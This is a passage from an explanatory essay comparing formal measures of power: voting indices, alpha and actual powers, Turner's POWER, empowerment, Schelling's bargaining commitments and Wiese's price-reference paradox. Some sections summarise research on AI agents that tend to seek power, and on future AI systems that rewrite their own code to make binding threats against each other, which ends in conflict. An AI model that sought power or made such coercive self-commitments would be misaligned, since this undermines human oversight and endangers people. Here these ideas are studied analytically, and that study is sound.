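One can avoid assumptions about probability by considering only what a player can guarantee, whatever the others do. A set of outcomes is an *alpha power* of a player if the player has an action that guarantees the outcome will be in that set. In the kitchen game, Ana can guarantee that somebody cleans by doing it herself. She can't guarantee that the kitchen stays dirty, because Ben might clean it.

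Coalitions have alpha powers too. In the company, Ana alone can guarantee that a motion fails, and with Ben or Carol she can guarantee that it passes. Neither Ben nor Carol can guarantee anything alone, but together they can block a motion. Ana's Penrose–Banzhaf index of 3/4 doesn't show that she can block a motion alone but needs Ben or Carol to pass one.

If a player can guarantee an outcome in some set, it can also guarantee an outcome in any larger set that includes the first. For example, if Ana can block a motion, she can also guarantee that it will either fail or pass. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*, point out that counting these larger sets as powers can hide differences between games. They therefore study *actual powers*, which are the exact sets of outcomes that remain possible after a player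 has chosen an action.

In one example, two robots control a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to the junior robot, which can send a command to open or close it. Delegation works in one version of the game, but in the other, the gate closes whenever the senior robot delegates.

| | Delegation works | Delegation is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Senior robot, alpha powers | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} |
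| Senior robot, actual powers | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} |
| Junior robot, alpha powers | {open, closed} | {open, closed} |
| Junior robot, actual powers | {open, closed} | {open, closed} |

Only the senior robot's actual powers differ between the two versions. When delegation is broken, the senior robot has no action that leaves both outcomes possible. Actual powers are useful for describing people who leave choices to others. A host who can cook fish, cook pasta, or let her guests choose has the same alpha powers as a host who has to choose for them, but she has one more actual power.

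The last two rows of the table are harder to accept, because the junior robot has the same powers in both, even though its command matters when delegation works and has no effect when delegation is broken. The senior robot might open or close the gate whatever the junior robot commands, so the junior robot can't rule out either outcome in either version. Probabilities would distinguish the two versions. If the senior robot picks each of its actions a third of the time, the junior robot decides the outcome a third of the time when delegation works and never when it is broken.

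Much of the work on these concepts concerns which combinations of powers are possible. If each player's actions are available whatever the other does, and Ana can guarantee that a window is open, then Ben can't guarantee that it is closed. Without that assumption, players can have powers that conflict. If there is only one chair in a room, either of two people can guarantee that they themselves are sitting in it, but they can't both do so at once. Chen and colleagues identify the exact conditions that two players' actual powers must satisfy, with and without the assumption. Their *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026) drops the assumption and extends the result to any finite number of players. Games with more than two players need extra conditions, because the powers of overlapping coalitions must be compatible.

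None of this gives a number or a complete ranking. Ben-Naim and Lorini (2014) rank players in *Evaluating Power of Agents from Dependence Relations in Boolean Games*, but their method requires knowing everyone's goals. In their preferred definition, Mary depends on Bill if everyone except Bill, acting together, can't guarantee her goal. If Mary wants her car repaired and Bill is the only mechanic in town, he has power over her. In the company, anyone who wants a motion to pass depends on Ana, but someone who wants it to fail depends on nobody, because any two of the three owners can block it.

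### The average over random goals

Power can also be measured by averaging how well a player could do across many imaginary goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They wanted to know whether AI agents would tend to keep their options open, whatever their goals. In a simple case, each outcome gets a random value between 0 and 1, and the player picks the best one available. Their measure, POWER, is the average value of that pick over all possible values of the outcomes.

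With n outcomes, the best value is at most x exactly when all n values are at most x, which has probability xⁿ, so the average best value is n/(n + 1). One outcome therefore gives a POWER of 1/2, two give 2/3, and three give 3/4.

A player with no choice still has a POWER of 1/2, although on Armstrong's view such a player has no power. Subtracting 1/2 fixes this, giving 0, 1/6 and 1/4 for one, two and three options. The amount to subtract depends on the scale, and would be 50 if values ran from 0 to 100. Turner and colleagues do not need to subtract anything because they only compare situations with each other.

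If the player moves through a series of situations, the definition is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total value the player can get starting from situation s, and R(s) is the value of s itself, which the player can no longer affect. Each step counts for a fraction γ as much as the one before it, and γ is close to 1 for a patient player. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

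Suppose someone can stay in a living room as long as she likes, but has to come back to it after each step on the balcony. Her POWER in the living room is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). For a very impatient person this is close to 2/3, the value for a free choice between two places. For a very patient person it is close to 7/12, because she has to spend half her time indoors even if she loves the balcony.

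Turner and colleagues show that the best course of action doesn't always lead to the most POWER. Suppose one road leads directly to two villages, and another leads directly to a third village and by a detour to the first two. The second road has a POWER of 3/4 and the first has 2/3. But if each village is equally likely to be the best, the first road is the better choice two-thirds of the time, because it avoids the detour. These numbers come from a case that Turner and colleagues work out.

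### Which goals, and whose skill?

The average depends on which goals are included and how likely each one is. During a talk Turner gave on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as TurnTrout, a listener objected that power only shows up with a very specific choice of probabilities. If most of the goals were strange, such as a wish to be unable to do anything, switching oneself off could have the highest POWER. Turner replied that when the number of situations is finite, one can treat them all alike by drawing their values independently from the same distribution. He didn't claim to have an equally neutral choice when there are infinitely many possible goals.

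Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on how probable each goal is. If the only possible goal is to be in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. But suppose one situation offers copies of all the options in another, plus some more. If we start with any probabilities for the goals and exchange the values of different outcomes in every possible way, the situation with more options has at least as much POWER as the other in at least half of the resulting cases. So for each distribution that favours the dead end, there is another that favours the situation with more options.

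This leaves open how to count outcomes. If tea and coffee are the only outcomes, a person who can choose between them has a POWER of 2/3. If we count tea in a red cup and tea in a blue cup as separate outcomes with independent values, her POWER rises to 3/4, even if nobody cares about the cup.

POWER also assumes that the player always finds the best plan. Some action available to you would pick a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In his talk, Turner imagined someone facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Some bizarre series of twitches might incapacitate any soldier who saw it, which would make the person's POWER high. He proposed instead calculating how well the person would do on each goal with the plans they could actually find.

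In an example from the paper, an agent can reach five final outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action out of an enormous number. If the outcomes have independent values between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 if it learns how to reach the three easy outcomes, and to 5/6 if it also finds the two hidden actions. So an agent can gain power by learning, even if its environment doesn't change. When a listener asked how to define which plans a human can find, Turner suggested limiting the information or the search time, but said he had no clean answer.

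### POWER with more than one player

Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends the measure to several players. A player's POWER is the best result it could get for each of its possible goals, given the other players' strategies, averaged over those goals.

Suppose Ana and Ben each put down a coin at the same time. Ana wins £1 if both coins show the same side, and Ben wins £1 if they don't. If both always play heads, Ana wins, but Ben could have won by playing tails. Each has a POWER of 1, so the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can do better than 50p on average, so the total is 1. If Ana chooses at random and Ben always plays heads, Ana's POWER is 1, Ben's is 1/2 and the total is 1.5.

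This is a *constant-sum* game, because the winnings always add up to £1. Stavrianos proves that in any constant-sum game, the players' POWER adds up to at least the constant, and equals it only in equilibrium. This is because the best result each player could get is at least as good as what it actually gets, and the actual results add up to the constant. The best results add up to the same total only if no player could have done better, that is, in equilibrium. The result also holds when the players' goals are random, as long as their rewards always add up to the same amount.

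Stavrianos concludes that as players get better, POWER becomes scarce, and one player tends to gain it only at the expense of another. One reader found this obvious, since playing a constant-sum game well leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had first expected total POWER to be the same however people played. The reader then realised that POWER measures how well a player could do if everyone else carried on as before, not how likely that player is to win.

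Another reader was troubled that the players have more POWER in total the worse they play, and suggested calculating each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought that forcing a changing total to be constant would be misleading, and that our intuitions about power are wrong here. Based on the proof, the amount above the constant can be interpreted as the sum of what each player could gain by correcting their own mistakes while the others' play stayed the same. If Ana and Ben both play heads, this is the £1 that Ben could win by switching. Ana and Ben can't both have that pound, so it would be wrong to think of total POWER as a stock of something that they share.

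Turner first considered defining a player's power as what the player could achieve against everyone else's best efforts to stop it. This is close to the idea behind alpha powers. In the coin game, Ana's power would be 50p on average, however Ben played. Stavrianos's definition does take account of Ben's behaviour, but a reader pointed out that one has to know or predict that behaviour first. Since people's behaviour normally depends on what they want, this version of POWER is hard to use before anyone's preferences are known.

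For games that aren't constant-sum, Stavrianos only has conjectures. He suspects that if the players always want the same thing, their total POWER is as high as it would be if each had everyone else's full cooperation. This can't be true of every equilibrium. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 2 if they both go to a café, 1 if they both go to the station, and 0 if they miss each other. Both going to the station is an equilibrium, because neither would gain by going to the café alone. Each then has a POWER of 1, although it would be 2 with the other's full cooperation.

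### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), were looking for a single quantity that would be useful to any animal or machine. Sugar is useful to a bacterium, social rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person, and all of these give their owner more options. Counting the available actions isn't enough, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat an agent's actions as signals sent to its own later sensors through a channel that may be noisy. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information that the actions could carry:

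Empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses a given number of steps later, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence. I(A; S) is the average number of bits that S reveals about A. The maximum is taken over all possible choices of p(a). The agent needn't follow the p(a) that gives this maximum, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that even an agent that seeks empowerment would normally choose its actions differently.

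If nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart. A heater with four settings that feel different gives 2 bits. If it is jammed on one setting, it gives 0. Noise reduces empowerment. A light switch that always works gives 1 bit, but one that does the opposite of what it should a tenth of the time gives about 0.53. If it does the opposite half the time, the switch has no effect on the light's chance of being on, and empowerment is 0.

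When the options are all equally easy to reach, POWER and empowerment rank situations in the same order, but they grow very differently:

| Distinct options | POWER | POWER minus 1/2 | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.499 | 9.97 |

POWER never exceeds 1, while each doubling of the options adds another bit of empowerment. The two measures can therefore rank a gamble and a certain outcome differently. An equal chance of getting 2 or 10 options has an average POWER of 0.79, slightly less than the 0.80 of having 4 options for certain. But its average empowerment is 2.16 bits, more than the 2 bits from 4 certain options.

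Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if the agent senses only the visible page, but different results if it also feels its hands move. Similarly, if you can make a particular neuron fire but perceive no effect, this adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see it fire. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix to specify which parts of the future count.

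Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead one looks. Suppose a lift goes from the lobby to either of two floors and then has to return. A passenger starting in the lobby could be on either floor after an odd number of steps, but she is always back in the lobby after an even number, so her empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0. Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment because, in such cases, it never settles on a value as one looks further ahead. A patient passenger's POWER in the lobby does settle, at 7/12.

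Turner and colleagues also object that looking only at the end result misses control over what happens on the way. Suppose one restaurant offers two set menus, each with a lunch and a dinner, and another lets guests choose each meal separately from the same dishes. If we count only dinner, empowerment is 1 bit at both restaurants. If we average the value of the two meals, POWER is about 0.62 with set menus and 0.67 with free choice. They accept that measuring empowerment over whole sequences of events could fix this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) does so, and its definition gives 1 bit for the set menus and 2 bits for free choice.

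### Control over things that nobody cares about

Empowerment counts every difference that the agent can perceive, whether or not it matters to anyone. Klyubin and colleagues consider an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash of light. If evolution maximised empowerment, the animal would keep both its eyes and its flash, even if they had no practical use.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use empowerment to help people, as some researchers now propose for language models and their users, though it might be harmless for an animal. Suppose an assistant can give a cold tenant one of two remote controls. One changes the wallpaper to any of 1,000 colours, and the other turns the heating on or off. The wallpaper control gives about 10 bits of empowerment and the heating control gives 1, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would hand over the wallpaper control.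 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large, even if the device that gives less empowerment would let the person attain every goal they might have.

The other measures have similar weaknesses. The voting indices treat a motion to sell the company the same as a motion to rename its newsletter. Alpha and actual powers list what a player can guarantee, but not which of the items are worth having. POWER gives outcomes different values, but the values are random, so the wallpaper control would score 0.999 and the heating control 0.67.

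A device can also give someone a lot of influence but none of the results they want. Suppose the labels on the heating control's two buttons are swapped. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because the buttons still have different effects. POWER is still 0.67, because it assumes the tenant makes the best possible choice. But if she trusts the labels, she always gets the worse of the two outcomes. Her POWER is then 1/3 when calculated from what she would actually do, less than the 1/2 she would have with no control at all.

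Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that would detect both problems. It starts from a list of goals a person might have. For each goal, it takes the probability C that she would attain it if she tried, and then combines these probabilities:

Individual power = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all the goals

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable success gets extra weight over a fair chance of it. If the tenant's possible goals are a warm flat and a cool one, and the heating control works, her probability of success is 1 for each goal and her individual power is 1 bit. If the control works half the time for either goal and ζ = 2, her individual power is −1 bit. If the control's labels are swapped and she trusts them, both probabilities are 0 and her individual power is minus infinity.

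Empowerment and individual power can disagree even in environments without irrelevant controls or swapped labels. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random environments of this kind and found that the two scores were correlated but agreed on which situation was best only about half the time. Measuring individual power doesn't require knowing which goal the tenant has, but somebody still has to list the possible goals. If that list contained only wallpaper colours, the wallpaper control would again score highest.

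## Can giving up the ability to change a decision make a player stronger?

A player who loses an option can't gain POWER or empowerment if everyone else carries on as before. But others may notice the loss and act differently, and the economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this possibility. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the first major book on game theory, and then kept seeing examples of it during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

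Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Any price in between is better for both than no deal. The buyer can announce that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller knows that he would. Schelling's solution is for the buyer to make the announcement true through an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying it, so the seller has to choose between selling for $16,000 and not selling.

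This seems to refute Armstrong's claim that players who can't change any of their decisions have no power. The buyer gets a better price because he can no longer afford to change his mind.

### Locking the steering wheel

The game of Chicken shows the same effect more starkly. Ana and Ben drive towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Ana's number again comes first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
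|---|---|---|
| **Ana swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ana goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If they choose at the same moment, there is one equilibrium in which only Ana swerves and another in which only Ben does, and the payoffs are the same for both drivers. But if Ana locks her steering wheel before Ben decides, and he sees her do it, he gets −1 if he swerves and −10 if he goes straight. He therefore swerves, and Ana gets her best outcome by giving up her only choice.

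Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, which concerns who could still have prevented an accident once the other party no longer could. Ana leaves the last clear chance with Ben. Only he can now avoid the crash, so the burden of doing so falls on him.

Locking in a choice doesn't help in every game. In the kitchen game, if Ana commits to leaving the kitchen dirty, Ben leaves it too and both get 0, as before. If she commits to cleaning, he lets her do all the work and she gets −1. She would do better with a *conditional* commitment to clean if Ben cleans and not otherwise. Ben would then get 2 for cleaning and 0 for leaving it, so both would clean. Schelling makes a similar point about companies, whose legal privileges include the "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money.

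### Power before and after the commitment

The Görlach–Motz formula measures what a player would lose by acting on another player's preferences. If we apply it before Ana touches the wheel, it assigns her more power than Ben. With her own preferences, she locks the wheel straight and gets 1. With Ben's preferences, she would lock it into a swerve so that he could go straight, and by her real preferences she would get −1, a loss of 2. A local dictator would get the same two payoffs, so Ana's power is 2/2 = 1. Ben would swerve even if he had Ana's preferences, so his power is 0/2 = 0.

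After Ana has locked the wheel, her preferences no longer change anything. Giving Ben her preferences makes no difference either, because she also wants him to swerve. The formula becomes 0/0 for both players. Görlach and Motz exclude such cases by assuming that the players have a conflict of interest over the outcomes they can still bring about. Here they have none, because Ben can only swerve or crash, and neither player wants a crash. Without that conflict, neither would gain anything by controlling the other's remaining decisions, so Armstrong's bargaining rule fails too.

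The formula is also undefined when all the members of a committee agree. For that case, Görlach and Motz suggest giving a member a power of 1 if changing her vote would change the result, and 0 otherwise. If we applied the same rule to the locked wheel, Ben would have a power of 1 and Ana 0. Empowerment ranks them in the same order, with 1 bit for Ben, who can still cause a crash, and 0 for Ana. Both measures correctly describe who controls what happens next, but they rank Ben above Ana even though he has lost.

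Armstrong's claim can survive this if we look at the earlier decision. Ana could have left the wheel alone or locked it the other way, and what she did depended on what she wanted. She exercised her power when she locked the wheel, just as the ruler in the first section exercised hers by signing an irrevocable order. A measure of power therefore has to specify a moment. Suppose a coin toss decides which driver can lock the wheel first. By the Görlach–Motz formula, their power is then:

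| Moment | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After Ana wins the toss | 1 | 0 |
| After Ana locks her wheel | undefined | undefined |

A commitment can even raise a player's power, as measured afterwards, if the player's influence was hurting it. In the earlier three-player bargain, player 3's power was −0.25. Görlach and Motz note that player 3 would do better if it could commit to accepting any offer from player 2, because player 1 would then have to make player 2 a better offer. Player 3's preferences would no longer affect the outcome, so its power would rise to 0.

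### Players who never chose to be bound

Looking for an earlier decision works well for an agent with fixed instructions. In one of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house, and the directors can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the agent gets the low price without deciding anything. The power belongs to the directors, because the price might change if they wanted something else, but would stay the same even if the agent secretly sided with the seller.

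Sometimes a player benefits from a constraint that nobody chose. Schelling observes that a government too weak to collect its own taxes may receive aid that a stronger one would not. He compares this weakness to what the economist Arthur Smithies called "coercive deficiency", the tactic of deliberately spending a year's budget so early that the need for more money becomes urgent. Suppose two agencies run out of money in June and receive the same emergency grant, but only one of them planned to run out. That agency exercised power, while the other was lucky, like the player who receives 90% of a cake without making any decisions.

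The secret ballot differs because it strengthens a voter through a restriction she did not choose. A voter who can't prove how she voted can't sell her vote, but she is also safe from an employer who threatens to dismiss her for voting the wrong way. This increases her power because her vote now depends on her own preferences instead of her employer's. We don't need to look for an earlier decision of hers, because she can still decide how to vote.

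A stubborn temperament is harder to classify. Suppose Ana can't lock her wheel and the drivers choose simultaneously, but Ben knows that she would rather crash than be the only one to swerve. Her utility for swerving alone then falls from −1 to −20. Going straight is now better for her whatever Ben does, so he swerves. If she had Ben's preferences, she would swerve and he would go straight. The formula therefore gives Ana a power of 1 and Ben a power of 0, although she has not committed to anything.

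But suppose Ana has ordinary preferences and freezes at the wheel. Ben still swerves, but her preferences now have no effect and the formula is again undefined. An observer would see the same drive in both cases. Anyone applying the formula has to decide whether Ana's stubbornness is part of what she wants or part of her circumstances. It seems natural to treat a grudge as a preference and a seizure as a circumstance, but many temperaments fall between the two.

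People who aren't stubborn can also benefit from imitating those who are. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) mentions a line of theory in which even a small chance that some bargainers are truly stubborn lets the others build up commitment power. Unlike the truly stubborn, the imitators have decided how to behave.

### When commitment fails

A commitment doesn't influence people who don't know about it. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter in a culture where signing a certain oath makes an offer binding. If their letters cross, the buyer may have sworn to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to accept no less than $19,000, so there is no sale. Someone who is known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no letter can arrive in time to deter them. Being out of reach can also protect people from threats, but only if they become unreachable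 before the other side commits itself.

The other side also has to believe that the commitment will hold. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party would probably accept, because the buyer won't pay more than $16,000 while the bet stands, so the third party will never collect on it. Schelling suggests that the buyer could bet with many people, which would make it too expensive for the seller to negotiate with all of them.

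A threat is especially hard to believe if carrying it out would also hurt the person who made it. Once such a threat has failed, both sides would prefer that it not be carried out, so any visible loophole weakens it from the start. One remedy is to divide the threat into smaller ones. A government that receives aid may not believe that a donor would stop all payments over some misused funds. The donor can instead make a small cut each time funds are misused, and the first few cuts will show that it carries out its threats.

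A commitment can also be too ambitious. If the seller needs at least $17,000, the buyer's bet prevents a sale that would have benefited both.

The worst outcome occurs when both players commit to incompatible positions. Suppose Ana must decide whether to lock her wheel without knowing whether Ben has locked his, and the probability that he has is q. If she locks hers, her expected payoff is (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q. If she waits and then swerves, it is −q, assuming that Ben also swerves if his wheel is unlocked. Locking is better if q is below 10%. The calculation would be the same if nobody could lock anything and q were the probability that Ben goes straight. So when neither driver can see the other's commitment, being able to commit only means that they play Chicken earlier.

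How much damage this does depends on whether the players can back down. Chlaß and Miettinen report that when players can revoke their commitments at a cost that everyone knows, theory predicts an efficient agreement, so commitment typically affects only how much each player gets. They also cite a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen in which attempts to commit only sometimes succeed. In that model's only equilibrium, by contrast, both players try to claim everything.

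### Racing to commit first

If the first player to commit wins, both have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this rush could lead to disaster among agents who care only about the expected consequences of their actions. He called such agents bullies, because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats. His main concern was future AI systems that could bind themselves by rewriting their own code.

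In such a race, a player can effectively move first even if she acts later by the clock. Suppose Ana goes straight whatever anyone else does, and Ben knows her well enough to predict this. He will swerve even if he has to choose an hour before she does, because he learned her policy before he settled his own. Ben's ability to predict Ana helps her and hurts him. He could avoid this by refusing to think about Ana until he has made up his mind, but then she can't rely on him to swerve, and they may crash.

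*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One regards any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, they end up at war. Ana and Ben can fail in the same way over the tax return and the bicycle. Suppose Ana has committed to refusing anything below 1.6, her gain under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and Ben to refusing anything below 4, his gain under the Nash solution. They can't make a deal and both get 0, though each has only insisted on a share that is fair under a respectable theory.

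One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have learned enough to choose well. Another is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas a program might be able to, and that AI systems may care less about their reputations. These replies show how a disaster could happen, but not how likely it is, and Kokotajlo wasn't certain that the problem is big.

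Conditional commitments help in the kitchen example, where both flatmates prefer shared work to the default. They are less useful in Chicken, because each driver wants the other to swerve. Ben could resolve to go straight against anyone who locks their wheel. If Ana knows this in advance, she will leave her wheel unlocked. But if she locks it without finding out how he would respond, his resolution causes a crash. The race to commit first gives her a reason not to find out.

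In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence could escape the other side's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author added that the argument had a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the proposal might still keep a slight conflict between two commitments from escalating into a disaster.

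### Do people take advantage of commitment?

Chlaß and Miettinen tested this with 288 students in Jena, Germany. In each pair, a proposer suggested how to divide €12 and a responder set the smallest amount they would accept. If the offer was below that amount, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. The students played 16 rounds in the same role, each with a new opponent.

Different students played each of three versions of the game. In the basic version, the proposer made an offer without knowing the responder's minimum. In the second, the responder could first commit to a minimum, which the proposer then saw. In the third, both players could commit at the same time, and both saw any commitments before the proposer made an offer.

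If everyone were selfish and rational, the proposer would take all €12 in the basic version. In the second version, the responder would commit to €10, leaving the proposer with the €2 they would get without a deal. Chlaß and Miettinen expected the same result in the third version, because a proposer gains nothing by committing. The proposer does better by waiting for the responder to commit and then claiming whatever is left.

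Responders used only part of their advantage. Their average commitment was about €6.40, well above the minimums that responders set in the basic version. None committed to €10, and the most common commitment was an equal split. Proposers in the basic version were much greedier, although their position mirrored that of a responder who can commit. When both players could commit, responders stayed even closer to the equal split, and proposers often committed to half as well, though this couldn't help them.

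The ability to commit also made deals more reliable. In the late rounds, players wasted almost no money in either version with commitments, but still lost a significant amount through failed offers in the basic version. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain the results. A responder who commits to a high minimum leaves the proposer with few choices, and a proposer who resents this can turn down the deal.

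Commitment moved the division in the direction Schelling would have expected, and simultaneous commitments did not lead to the deadlock he feared. But €12 has an obvious equal split that both players can settle on. The software also made every commitment visible and impossible to break, while real negotiators first have to convince each other that their commitments are binding.

A player can give up the ability to change a decision by hiring someone else to bargain, but this can backfire. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied a game in which players could bargain through delegates. When a responder used a delegate without the proposer observing it, the responder's share fell, because people expected the delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms chose between paying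 their managers for profits alone and adding a bonus for sales. In theory, owners should choose the bonus, because it commits their managers to compete aggressively. Most owners didn't, and they were right, because managers with different contracts didn't behave as the theory predicted.

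## Why do parties disagree about how much power each one holds?

Schelling's buyer gets the house for $16,000 only if the seller believes his bet really binds him. If she thinks he can get out of it, they disagree about his strength and may lose the sale. Parties disagree about power for at least four reasons. They may mean different things by the word, value the same decisions differently, have different information about what would happen without a deal, or read the same information in their own favour. Better information can in principle settle a disagreement about facts, though each side may have reasons to hide what it knows. It helps less with bias, and it can't settle what "power" should mean or whose valuation should count.

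### An emperor, a founder and a farmer

Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, expected foreign envoys to bring gifts and make a show of submission. He then sent them home with gifts often worth more than theirs. Whether the emperor or the envoys had more power depends on what one means by power. John Wentworth uses the story in *Three Notions of “Power”* to distinguish dominance from bargaining power.

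Dominance is about who backs down. If Bob backs down when Alice is aggressive, and Carol backs down when Bob is aggressive, Carol will usually back down for Alice too. People and many other animals form consistent orders like this, so we can speak of a single ranking, and Zhu Di was at the top of his.

Bargaining power is the ability to get things from others in trade, which mostly means money. Instagram had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. Its co-founder Kevin Systrom presumably became very rich, but few people had ever had to obey him. Wentworth also explains why a single number can represent this kind of power. When many people trade many things, there is usually some way to pass a little value from any person to any other, so everything has a price and everyone has a budget.

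His third notion of power is the ability to get what you want. In 1774, during a smallpox epidemic in England, the farmer Benjamin Jesty deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a milder disease that he knew would protect them. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year, despite his authority and wealth. In a perfectly efficient market, Jesty's kind of power would be the same as bargaining power, because paying someone to do a job would never be worse than doing it yourself. But hardly anyone could have sold the king this protection, and he would have had trouble telling a real expert from a charlatan. This kind of power also can't be represented by one number, because someone who can prevent smallpox can't exchange that ability for a proof of a famous conjecture.

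Learning more about Louis XV and Jesty would not settle which of them was more powerful, because that depends on what we count as power. The measures in the earlier sections also count different things. Dahl's M measures whether other people do as they are told, a player's share of the total measures bargaining power, and Turner's POWER measures the ability to attain goals.

The boundaries are less clear than the three stories suggest. A robber with a gun uses dominance to get money, and money can buy guns. Wentworth thinks that dominance is a simple evolved way to avoid harmful fights, and that more capable agents, such as future AI systems, would not rely on it much. One reader thought he had this backwards, because defence, law and taxes depend on dominance. Part of this dispute is again about what "dominance" means. If it means an instinct to back down, cleverer agents may well lose it.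 But it can also mean the ability to make others worse off, which is the power behind Harsanyi's threats, and cleverness alone doesn't make an agent immune to those.

The emperor's gifts are also ambiguous. They suggest he had weak bargaining power if the ceremony was worth little to him. But if he valued the envoys' submission more than the gifts, he got what he wanted in exchange for things he could easily spare.

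### What counts as a normal price?

People who agree to discuss only power over others can still disagree about who has it. Wiese (2012), in *The Shapley-Emerson framework and the power-definition paradox*, repeats an old objection to Dahl's definition, that in every exchange both sides do something they would not otherwise have done. If a customer pays a plumber £300 to mend a pipe on a Sunday night, the customer gets the plumber to work and the plumber gets the customer to pay.

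Wiese observes that in everyday speech, the customer has power over the plumber if the price is too low, which is called exploitation, and the plumber has power over the customer if it is too high, which is called profiteering. Judging whether a price is too low or too high requires a reference price that counts as normal or fair. The customer may think of the £120 that a weekday visit costs, while the plumber thinks of what other plumbers charge at night. They can therefore agree on the facts of the job and the bill but disagree about who took advantage of whom.

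Wiese makes this precise with a small market for gloves. A single glove is worthless and a pair is worth 1. One seller has a left glove, and four buyers each have a right glove. Wiese predicts what each player gets using the *Shapley value*, which is a player's average contribution when the players arrive in random order. (The Shapley–Shubik voting index applies the same idea to votes.) The seller completes a pair unless she arrives first, so she gets 4/5. The buyers split the remaining 1/5 equally and get 1/20 each. Each buyer would expect the same amount if the left glove sold for 4/5 and each had a one-in-four chance of getting it.

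Under one of Wiese's definitions, the seller has power over a buyer if she is better off, and he is worse off, than in the normal situation. Wiese supposes that the two would normally split the gain equally, and by that standard the seller has power over the buyer. But someone else might say that right gloves are plentiful, so the buyers who own them should normally get nothing and the seller's left glove should sell for 1. The same definition then gives the buyer power over the seller, because she gets less than 1.

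| Normal situation | Seller, compared with normal | Buyer, compared with normal | Who has power over the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two split the gain equally | 4/5 − 1/2 = 3/10 | 1/20 − 1/2 = −9/20 | Seller |
| The left glove sells for 1 | 4/5 − 1 = −1/5 | 1/20 − 0 = 1/20 | Buyer |

A more neutral reference point would be what each player would get if the other left. Wiese calls this the "where would you be without me" comparison. It resembles the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 claim that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. If one buyer leaves, three remain and the seller's value falls from 4/5 to 3/4, a loss of 1/20. If the seller leaves, the buyer's value falls from 1/20 to 0, also a loss of 1/20, so by this test neither has power over the other.

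Any two players in any game would lose the same amount by parting if everyone gets their Shapley value, a property Roger Myerson wrote about in 1980. The buyer has little to lose because he was already getting such a bad deal. In Emerson's own example, two children, Ana and Ben, play together. If Ben finds a second playmate, Ana has to play Ben's favourite game more often to keep him. Both would then lose about equally if they stopped playing together, although Ben gets his way most of the time.

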